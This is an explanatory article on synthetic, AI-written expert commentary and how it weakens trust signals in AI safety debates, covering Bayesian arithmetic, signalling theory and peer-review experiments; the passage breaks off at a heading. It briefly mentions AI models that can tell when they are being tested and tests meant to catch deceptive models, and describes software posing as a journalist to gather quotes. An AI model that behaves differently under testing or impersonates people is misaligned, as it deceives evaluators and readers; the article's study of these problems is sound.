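# Synthetic expert commentary and trust in scientific discussion of AI safety

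## What synthetic expert commentary is and how readers judge AI safety claims

Synthetic expert commentary is a comment, review, quote or endorsement written wholly or mostly by an AI system and presented as a qualified person's own judgement. In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, vice president and general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. Chen was collecting quotes for Acutus, a news site that passed off AI-written articles as independent journalism.

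That exchange involved a real expert and a fake journalist. The reverse, in which software supplies the expert and a human reporter, editor or official asks the questions, needs no better technology. Both depend on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write and answer in ordinary language. An LLM can produce a fluent paragraph on almost any subject in seconds. This matters for AI safety claims because most people who have to act on them know them only through what experts write and say. AI safety claims are statements about how dangerous or safe an AI system is, or whether a safeguard works.

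### Four forms of misleading expertise

Complaints about "fake experts" tend to run together four situations that differ in what is false.

An invented expert is a named specialist who does not exist. In *Virtual reality*, an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, Waugh (2025) examined one called "Rebecca Leigh", whom the essay-writing company Academized presented as a biochemist and science educator. Leigh offered a journalist a detailed comment on the carbon footprint of avocados. She had also commented on employee benefits, business degrees and music streaming, and Fortune had quoted her on budgeting. The correspondence ended after an emailed request for a photograph of Leigh with a hand in front of her face, a pose that image generators had trouble with. Academized said that the profile described one of its writers under a false name and photograph, and that it forbids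 its writers to use AI in their papers. If a human wrote the comments, Leigh was an invented expert but her commentary was not synthetic.

An impersonated expert is a real specialist whose name or likeness someone uses, without consent, to present words the specialist neither wrote nor approved. The specialist's degree, university post and publications are all genuine, so a reader who checks them is reassured.

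The authorship is also false when a real expert knowingly signs text that an AI wrote. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into an LLM and submits the output has signed a judgement they never made. The boundary is unclear, because a specialist who works out an argument and has an LLM tidy the English has still made the judgement. Disclosing the use of AI removes the deception altogether. Bak-Coleman (2026) used AI extensively to build the charts in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post criticising the organisations that test AI models, and told readers so in a footnote.

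A real expert may also write every word of a commentary but hide a payment or other interest, so that only the expert's independence is false. This practice is much older than LLMs. Johnston found an example on Acutus, which quoted the president of a public relations firm as an outside voice without telling readers that the firm appeared to run the site.

Payment alone does not put an expert in this group. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would pay for the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic thought the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)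 also conceded that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Readers who know all this can decide how much to discount Accenture's findings, which they could not do if the fee were undisclosed.

| Form | What is false | Is it synthetic? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented expert | The person, and so the authorship and independence too | Yes, if an AI wrote the text | A search for colleagues, professional registration or past work |
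| Impersonated expert | The authorship | Yes, if an AI wrote the text | A question to the specialist, at an address found elsewhere |
| Real expert who signs AI-written text | The authorship | Yes | A record of how the text came to be written |
| Real expert who hides a payment | The independence | No, unless an AI also wrote the text | Financial records or a disclosure rule |

Real cases mix these forms. A paid campaign can invent its experts, and Waugh describes a grey area in which the person is real but the expertise is bogus. The distinctions matter mostly for choosing a remedy, since an identity check will stop "Rebecca Leigh" but not a real professor with an undisclosed client.

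### Why AI safety claims lean on trust signals

A trust signal is a feature that a reader uses to judge a claim without checking it. Everyone relies on such features, and usually with good reason, since life is too short to repeat other people's experiments. The common ones each stand in for something the reader cannot see:

- a degree or professional title, for training in the subject;
- an affiliation, for an institution that chose the person and has a reputation to lose;
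- a favourable review, for a search for errors by someone able to find them;
- a count of supporters, for many people who reached the same view separately;
- a declaration of independence, for the absence of any reward for a particular answer;
- privileged access, for evidence that outsiders have not seen;
- a scholarly layout, for the research process that normally produces one.

Readers should weigh each of these by how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones, which statisticians call its likelihood ratio.

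Readers of AI safety claims often have little else to go on. Checking that a model cannot do something dangerous requires the model, the test material and the skill to run the test properly, all of which are scarce outside the companies. For instance, Anthropic released its September 2026 model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users only. The company ran its main risk tests on the version that the public cannot use. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Most of the experts also work for the developers, as an article in Fortune (2026) observed. Even skilled outsiders have to work out how a model that can tell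 it is being tested would behave elsewhere, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and they can run tests only because companies volunteer to let them.

So readers judge a safety claim by who vouches for it, and developers know this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it invites outside experts partly to validate safety claims and build trust. Some of these experts run their own evaluations, some review the company's methods, and others try the model on tasks from their own profession.

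A single endorsement can condense a lot of information, as one claim from the September release shows. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), which accompanies a new model and describes its tests, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research and development as low. It said that the model remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers, and that testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

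METR (2026) called its assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also used its knowledge of earlier models and general trends, and ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It took no payment. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. None of this makes the finding wrong, and METR disclosed all of it. But a policymaker who reads no further than the executive summary learns only that outside experts agreed, and could easily assume they had done a full independent replication.

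A reviewer may also agree with a conclusion but find the evidence for it weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report, which had concluded that there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed about the risk but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A summary saying only that METR agrees the risk is very low would be accurate but omit most of the review.

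By the autumn METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully re-examine either judgement, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

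That reputation is in dispute. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all of them. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who saw the full details would have materially less trust in an assessment, and Bak-Coleman suspects that the public would. The argument is about structure and appearance, and Bak-Coleman does not identify any assessment that these ties changed. The May review, in which METR publicly told a developer that its evidence fell short, is some evidence on the other side. Still, the dispute shows that when hardly anyone can repeat a test, people argue about whether to trust those vouching for the result, which makes convincing fake experts useful.

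### Where expert commentary enters a decision

Peer review is the most formal route. A journal or conference sends a manuscript to specialists, who look for errors and recommend whether to accept it. Readers treat acceptance as a reason to trust the paper, but they seldom learn who the reviewers were or how carefully they looked, so they have to assume that the reviewers were competent and read it. Outside reviews of company risk reports are similar, except that the company under review may be able to block publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say openly that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing.

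Preprints are papers that researchers post online before any review. Because no journal or conference has accepted them yet, their trust signals are the authors' affiliations and the layout. McIntosh (2026), in *Invisible Trust Markers*, illustrates the influence of layout with a three-page document that a Harvard Medical School professor posted on LinkedIn in February 2022. It argued that Covid restrictions had outlived their use, and it included a table with significance figures and a section of key takeaways. CNBC called it "a paper posted on LinkedIn", although it had not even appeared on a preprint server. The author was real and qualified, and no AI was involved. McIntosh worries that someone with no training in the field can now use a chatbot to give any claim the same appearance instantly.

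In a regulatory consultation, a public body publishes a proposal and invites written comments. The trust signals officials see are the number of people on each side and each commenter's identity and credentials, which the commenter usually supplies.

Readers trust an expert quoted in the press because they assume that a reporter found someone suitable and checked. Waugh's investigation shows how weak that check can be. Commercial services pass journalists' requests for comment to public relations people, who answer in the hope of a mention or a link. A consumer editor at The Sun told Waugh about a contact with no surname or agency name who often sent three or more ready-written comments within an hour, on virtually any subject. These cases come mostly from lifestyle and consumer journalism. AI safety is a smaller field, and its specialists would probably notice a colleague whom nobody had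 met, but a general reporter or a legislator's aide probably would not.

Open letters persuade through the number and eminence of their signatories, but a long list should impress readers only to the extent that the names represent separate judgements. Bak-Coleman makes this complaint about genuine organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum, which issued an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, has twelve members, many of which share funders and former staff. The twelve may therefore hold fewer than twelve independent opinions. Invented signatories also inflate the apparent number of separate judgements, and they take less effort to add.

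### Base rates and false positives

Anyone screening such material needs two quantities. The base rate is the share of all items that are synthetic or fraudulent. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that a test wrongly flags. A false positive rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of flagged items are synthetic, because that share also depends on the base rate.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments on a draft AI rule and 20 of them are synthetic, a base rate of 2%. The agency runs an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a passage. The detector catches 90% of synthetic comments and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 18 of the 20 synthetic comments, and it also flags 49 of the 980 genuine ones. Of the 67 flagged comments, only 18 are synthetic, about 27%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share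 of flagged items that are really synthetic is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same detector and a base rate of 30%, the share of flagged comments that are synthetic rises to 89%. If the base rate stays at 2% and the false positive rate drops to 0.1%, the detector flags about one genuine comment alongside the 18 synthetic ones, and the share is 95%.

Johnston ran the email from "Michael Chen" through a detector, which classified it as fully AI-generated, and considered the detector's near-zero false positive rate credible. Johnston did not have to rely on the detector, because searches found no reporter of that name connected with Acutus, the message came from a generic address, and the site's public code contained fields for an "AI interviewer". An official with a thousand comments can seldom investigate each one like that. Without some estimate of what share of comments are synthetic,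 the official also cannot tell whether a flagged comment is probably synthetic.

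## Why cheap imitation makes a credential weaker evidence

An official who cannot investigate every comment has to judge each one by how it reads, and a fluent, detailed comment usually seems to come from someone who knows the subject. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such an inference is safe. Employers cannot know in advance how productive an applicant will be, so they have to judge by the features they can see. Applicants cannot change some of these, such as age. They can acquire others, such as education, at a cost, and Spence calls these signals.

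If employers pay more for a signal, everyone has a reason to acquire it. A signal therefore stays informative only while acquiring it takes less time, effort or money for people who have the quality it indicates than for people who lack it.

Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches *y*\* ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

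If education becomes a hundred times cheaper for both groups, the old requirement no longer separates them, but the employer can fix this by raising it to between 100 and 200. If education costs both groups the same, however, no requirement works, because any level worth reaching for one group is worth reaching for the other. The employer then learns nothing from education and pays everyone the average.

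A detailed comment on an AI safety test used to resemble the education in Spence's example. A researcher who had spent years on such tests could write two good pages about a flaw in one in a morning. An outsider would have needed weeks of reading to produce anything similar, and few would have bothered. With an LLM, either of them can get a passable draft in a minute. Readers cannot fix this by demanding longer comments, more references or more technical detail, because the outsider can get those from the LLM just as easily.

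Spence limited the argument to people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation. That describes most people who answer a consultation, and an invented expert can disappear afterwards. An organisation such as METR, which publishes one assessment after another, has more to lose from a bad one. The model also depends on employers seeing how their recruits perform and revising their beliefs about education. A policymaker who trusted an endorsement of a safety claim may wait years to learn whether the claim was true, so a signal could keep persuading people long after it had stopped being useful evidence.

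### What happened when cover letters became cheap

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests fairly directly whether a signal becomes weaker evidence once it is easy to imitate. It studies Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers hire people for short jobs such as building a website. Applicants send a price and a short written proposal, and the paper measures how closely each proposal addressed the job on offer. Before LLMs, this tailoring took effort and predicted whether the applicant would finish the job, so employers had good reason to value it. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 price cut, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.

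Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a one-click tool, launched on the same site in April 2023, that wrote tailored cover letters for some paying members. Employers could not see who had used it. Across more than five million letters, the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers with more hiring experience reacted more strongly, as Spence's account of feedback would suggest. They also began to rely on the site's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and which an LLM cannot improve.

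The harm to the market is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total economic benefit fell by only 1%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion in the five months after the launch. Both studies use data from the same website, so their agreement about the signal is weaker confirmation than it looks.

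Readers of AI safety claims would probably adapt in the same way, by paying more attention to people they already know. That would help against invented experts, but it would also make it harder for an unknown researcher with a correct criticism to get attention, just as Cui and colleagues expect the shift towards reputation to favour established workers over newcomers. Freelancer's score is also based on ratings of finished jobs, whereas few experts on AI risk have a comparable record of correct predictions.

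### The arithmetic of an endorsement

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a signal loses. In terms of odds, where an even chance is 1 to 1, it reads:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*.

The prior odds are what the reader believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what the reader should believe afterwards.

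Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a safety claim is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a qualified expert publicly endorses 60% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. An endorsement is six times as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one, so it raises the odds that the claim is sound from even to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

Synthetic endorsements weaken this evidence. If one appears half the time whether or not the claim is sound, the reader sees an endorsement for 80% of sound claims (the half with a synthetic endorsement, plus 60% of the rest) and 55% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.45, so an endorsement now raises the reader's confidence in a claim only from 50% to 59%. This happens even though the real expert is as careful as before, because the reader can no longer tell which endorsements are real.

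If checks stop most of the fakes, so that a synthetic endorsement appears only 5% of the time, the ratio recovers to about 4.3. In general, if real experts endorse a share *a* of sound claims and *b* of unsound ones, and a synthetic endorsement appears with probability *s*, the ratio is

(*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

| Chance of a synthetic endorsement | Endorsement seen if the claim is sound | Endorsement seen if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an endorsement, from 50% |
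|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 86% |
| 5% | 62% | 14.5% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 20% | 68% | 28% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 1.45 | 59% |

The first few fakes weaken the evidence most. At 5%, they hardly change how often sound claims attract an endorsement, but they raise the figure for unsound claims by almost half. These posteriors also assume that the reader knows how common the fakes are. A reader unaware of them still applies the old ratio of 6 and is 86% confident even when 59% would be right.

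A missing endorsement, by contrast, is still as strong evidence as it was before. Without fakes, 40% of sound claims and 90% of unsound ones go unendorsed. When a synthetic endorsement appears half the time, both figures halve and their ratio stays the same. A reader who sees no endorsement, which now happens less often, should still lower their confidence that the claim is sound from 50% to about 31%.

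The calculation assumes that people fake endorsements regardless of whether a claim is sound. In practice, they may need fakes more for weak claims. If synthetic endorsements appeared for 80% of unsound claims and no sound ones, readers would see an endorsement for 82% of unsound claims and 60% of sound ones, so they should treat an endorsement as evidence against the claim.

A starting ratio of 6 may also be too high, since some credentials had weakened before LLMs existed. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) describes how universities and funders came to judge researchers by counting papers and citations. Researchers responded by splitting one result into several papers and trading citations, so the counts became a poorer guide to quality.

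### Why counts of supporters fail first

The likelihood ratios of independent endorsements multiply. If ten experts reach their verdicts separately and each verdict has a ratio of 6, the combined ratio is 6 to the tenth power, or about 60 million, which should convince even a sceptical reader. If one operator writes all ten comments, the other nine appear whenever the first does, whether or not the claim is sound. Each of those nine has a ratio of 1, so the ten together are no stronger evidence than one comment. If the operator would have posted them regardless of the truth, they are not evidence at all.

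Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. In a common statistical approximation, *n* judgements with pairwise correlation *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten supporters count as 1.8 and a hundred count as just under 2. The same arithmetic underlies Bak-Coleman's complaint about evaluators who share funders and former staff. It also applies to honest people who use the same LLM. If a hundred citizens each ask the same chatbot what is wrong with a bill and send an official the answer, the official receives little more than one analysis, even though all the signatures are real.

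A padded count of experts is also hard to detect. A single invented professor needs an identity that will hold up when someone searches for it, but hardly anyone looks up all forty names on a list. An LLM can also word every comment differently, so readers can't tell from the text that the comments share a source.

Fake supporters may also attract real ones. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), a law review article on realistic fabricated audio and video, describes "information cascades", in which people set aside their own knowledge and rely on what others seem to have established. Each person who joins makes the claim look better supported to the next. A few synthetic comments posted early could start such a cascade, and the genuine supporters who followed would add little independent judgement.

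### Looking convincing and being true

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, July 2026) extends this reasoning from endorsements to anything that looks convincing. It separates whether work achieves what it claims from whether it convinces its judges, and observers can see only the second. Genuine work nearly always looks convincing, so the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on how often work looks convincing when the claim behind it is false. Generative AI raises that rate because developers train models to produce text that people find plausible. That training doesn't guarantee that the text is true, though it often is.

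Their main example comes from their own field, in which software tries to reconstruct what a person is looking at from recordings of brain activity. If judges ask only whether the picture looks realistic, a genuine reconstruction might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, a ratio of 1.06. If judges must use the picture to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90. These illustrative figures show how a harder test can turn the same picture from almost worthless evidence into strong evidence.

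"Phantom evidence" is the gap between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they really have. A reader who sees a comment use exactly the right technical terms may feel that this could hardly happen by chance, but with an LLM it happens all the time. In one example from the paper, an observer thinks a convincing result would arise by luck once in a million attempts. It actually arises by luck once in 50, and someone makes 20 attempts and shows the best. The observer assigns the result a likelihood ratio of 900,000, when the true ratio is about 2.7. Anyone who has an LLM draft an expert comment 20 times and posts the best version misleads readers in the same way.

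Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. They add an account of where generative AI does its damage and propose a remedy, which is to find out how often the same process produces something convincing when the claim is false.

Readers seldom ask that question, because many of the features that persuade them do so without their noticing. McIntosh calls these structural cues "invisible trust markers", which others can copy to borrow legitimacy. Examples include a white coat in a hospital and a web address that imitates the ending Greek universities use. McIntosh, who trained in epidemiology, can sketch the layout of a research paper from memory and admits to trusting a document that follows it before reading any conclusion. Spence's theory explains why that habit used to be reasonable. Researchers learned the layout during a long training, so it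 distinguished them from other people even though they didn't mean it as a signal.

The essay offers examples but no measurements. One example shows how much can depend on such a cue. According to CNN, a US military analyst asked a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship's manifest, and it confidently reported components for a nuclear weapons programme. The chatbot was wrong, but someone caught the error in time. McIntosh worries about speed, because officials may act on a threat assessment within minutes, while a misleading post on LinkedIn draws objections over several days.

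### The liar's dividend

Readers who learn about synthetic commentary may start to doubt genuine experts, and some people will take advantage of that doubt. Chesney and Citron named this the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught out by a genuine recording can call it a fake. The dividend grows, they wrote, "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. Similarly, a company facing an expert's criticism, or a campaigner facing an expert's reassurance, can say that a bot wrote it.

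*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability, from the audience's point of view, that a genuine item is fake. A false denial is therefore more plausible when people believe that 30% of comments are synthetic than when they believe 2% are. Signatures that prove where an item came from eliminate the dividend for signed items but increase it for unsigned ones. This matters for AI safety because some of the best-informed critics work for AI companies and may not dare to sign.

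*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on international criminal trials, argues that claiming evidence is fake can have procedural value even if the judges aren't persuaded. Regulators with a deadline could face a similar problem if they had to establish who wrote each disputed comment.

The experiments so far concern politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal, then saw a response the researchers had written for the politician. When the report was in writing, falsely calling it misinformation raised support for the politician by about 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. The false claim mostly failed to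 raise support when the report was on video.

Expert commentary is nearly always text, so the relevant result is the less comforting one, for text. But it is uncertain how the politician's claims of fake news increased support. They did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and they were not clearly more effective than a plain denial. Some participants may have wanted a reason to stay loyal, and an AI company has fewer loyal supporters than a political party. Schiff and colleagues also did not find a general loss of trust in the media. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, describes a further experiment in which fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains.

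A later study challenged the finding that such claims don't work against video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Some then read an apology from the politician, and others read the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability more than a point higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the footage.

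The comparison exaggerates the liar's dividend, though, because no group saw the politician stay silent, and an apology for being drunk at work is also an admission. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The study is good evidence that a false claim can make people doubt genuine footage, but weaker evidence of how much a liar gains.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that a fake video still influenced even viewers who believed a warning that it was fake, although the wording of the task may have contributed to this result. A campaign to warn people about synthetic experts could therefore make real experts easier to dismiss without fully removing the influence of the fake ones.

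### Judging the content and ignoring the credentials

One reply is that credentials were always a poor substitute for thinking, and that readers should judge the content and ignore the name, because a good argument is good whoever or whatever wrote it. This reply has some merit. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that detecting AI text shows where a passage came from but not whether it is true, and a regulator who threw out every synthetic comment would lose some correct ones.

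Readers don't need to rely on a credential when they can easily check the content themselves. The clearest case is a proof that a computer can verify. If someone claims to have proved that a control program never exceeds a certain limit, the checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of the author's degree. People still have to decide whether the formal statement captures what they care about and whether its assumptions hold in the real world. Simpler cases are also common. If a commenter points out that the percentages in a risk report do not add up, or publishes a prompt that gets a public chatbot to give dangerous instructions, anyone can do the sum or try the prompt.

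Readers cannot judge a comment by its text alone when they have no access to the evidence behind it. Suppose a comment reports that an unreleased model attempted sabotage in none of 400 trials. An honest evaluator and a liar could write the same sentence, so readers cannot tell them apart by reading it more carefully. Kamitani and Shirakawa use information theory to argue that each step from the original data to the text to the reader's impression can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. Polishing the report adds no such information, and neither does an AI reviewer that sees only the report. For a result like this, most of the evidence readers have is the evaluator's identity, access to the model and track record.

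Many AI safety claims lie between these two cases. An argument about whether a test would catch a deceptive model may be checkable in principle, but a legislator's aide with only an afternoon cannot check it properly. The aide will judge whether it sounds right, and LLMs are very good at writing arguments that sound right. Even a reader who can check every point may get a distorted picture. An operator could submit a hundred comments that each make a valid point for the same side, and the reader would learn nothing from them about the other side.

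Developers and evaluators can make some claims checkable. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend tests on material that the system's makers have not seen, predictions published in advance, and checks that are easier to pass honestly than to fake, for which they cite Spence. If an outsider chooses the test questions after a model's training has ended and watches the test run, the developer cannot easily arrange the result. Readers then have to trust only that the outsider exists, chose the questions independently and reported the outcome honestly.

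## Experiments on how researchers, officials and AI systems respond

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name sways peer reviewers, who should be hard to impress with a name because they have the whole manuscript and an editor has asked them to check it. The experiment used a finance paper written by two members of the research team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so reviewers could not have been reacting to a difference in affiliation.

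### A famous name on a manuscript

A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, and the experimenters divided the recipients into five groups. In the three groups that give the cleanest comparison, reviewers agreed to take part without seeing an author's name, then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. These reviewers returned 313 reports.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
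|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, the Nobel laureate | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua, the early-career researcher | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

A rejection at this stage ends a paper's chances at the journal, whereas 93% of papers that the editor sends back for revision eventually appear there. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although every group had the same data and conclusions.

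Laureates probably write better papers on average, so a reviewer could reasonably treat the name as some evidence about whatever the reviewer cannot check. But the editor already knows the name and wants a separate opinion of the work. If reviewers raise their marks because of the name, an editor who also gives weight to it counts it twice.

The results suggest that impersonating a famous expert works better than inventing an obscure one. The paper did worse under an unknown name than under no name, so a forger who has only an obscure name to use might do better to omit it. An invented expert with an impressive career might do better than an obscure one, but the experiment did not test whether reviewers would believe that such a person existed.

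The experiment also used only one paper, one journal and one very eminent author. Reviewers knew that their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was about. The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. In another group, the invitation named Inoua, and the reviewers who accepted it were more lenient, with verdicts not significantly harsher than those on the anonymous version. Naming Smith in the invitation made researchers more willing to review. Of those who answered, 39% agreed, compared with 31% when the invitation named nobody.

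A respected institution seems to help less than a famous person. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. The scientists may have been more even-handed than usual because they were answering a survey, not deciding what to publish. None of the six disciplines was computer science.

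Evidence from computing points the other way. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the research, describes a computing conference where only some reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations. Those reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. This is the result closest to AI safety, and it suggests that a company's name can lead specialists, as well as the public, to judge a paper more favorably.

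### Whom readers suspect of using AI

Readers who know about synthetic text may look for signs of it to protect themselves. Experts in machine learning might be good at this, since they use LLMs constantly. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people with training in the field in *LLM or Human?*. Most had or were working towards a doctorate. The participants read abstracts of machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one edited by an LLM, and one written by an LLM from the full paper.

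The researchers randomly split the readers into two groups. They told one group how each abstract was produced and asked the other to guess. The 33 readers who guessed made 98 judgements.

| True origin | Guessed "human" | Guessed "human, edited by an LLM" | Guessed "LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Human, edited by an LLM | 11 | 18 | 4 |
| LLM | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Readers' guesses about AI involvement were no better than chance, though the readers were moderately confident in them. They suspected some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 judgements (56%) of abstracts written by humans alone, and in 35 of the 66 judgements (53%) of abstracts that an LLM had written or edited. The likelihood ratio of their suspicion was therefore about 0.94, which means it was essentially no evidence that an LLM had been involved.

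Their explanations show who is at risk of a false accusation. One reader thought a human-written abstract was by a non-native English speaker, then decided that an LLM might have written it. Another attributed a human's needlessly complicated phrases to an LLM. Others took missing results or poor academic style as signs of an LLM. These are individual remarks, and the study did not measure whether readers accuse non-native writers more often. But an unpolished style is common among people writing in a second language and among newcomers, who also lack a well-known name that would protect them from suspicion.

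False suspicion contributes to the liar's dividend, because a critic whose English is slightly odd is easier to dismiss as a bot. It can also harm people directly. Akpinar and colleagues recall that the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student over alleged AI use in an exam, largely because faculty thought the answers resembled ChatGPT's. The student admitted only to checking grammar with AI.

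Readers also rated their trust in each abstract on a scale from −2 to 2. Among those who had to guess the origin, average trust was 0.38 for human abstracts, 0.28 for edited ones and 0.51 for LLM-written ones. Among those who were told the origin, the figures were 0.78, 0.83 and 0.54. Trust was therefore higher with disclosure for abstracts that a human had written or drafted, but almost the same for LLM-written ones, although Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure may increase trust even in those. One plausible explanation is that disclosure removed the suspicion that an LLM had written the human abstracts and drafts, but 69 readers are too few to establish this. The LLM was also a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, and readers would probably find text from a current leading model at least as hard to identify.

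However, Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust because others saw their work as less legitimate. They also cite a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers could not reliably tell whether a text was written with AI help, but gave it less credit when they suspected it was. If both findings hold for safety research, authors who disclose their use of AI will always be penalized, while those who hide it will be penalized only when someone becomes suspicious.

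General readers are less suspicious of AI writing but no better at identifying it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 regular LinkedIn users four posts each, one written by a human and three revised by an LLM. The posts had no author names or labels. Revision had no detectable effect on trust, and readers identified it correctly 49% of the time. When unsure, they assumed a human had written the post.

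Some revisions raised trust. The most effective instruction told the LLM to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers could not check the addition, but they rated these posts as more trustworthy and more transparent. The posts were short and mostly about business, so the study provides little evidence about technical claims. Still, a policy analyst who asks an LLM to "improve" a comment on an AI rule could end up signing a comment made more convincing by an invented claim.

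### Letters to state legislators

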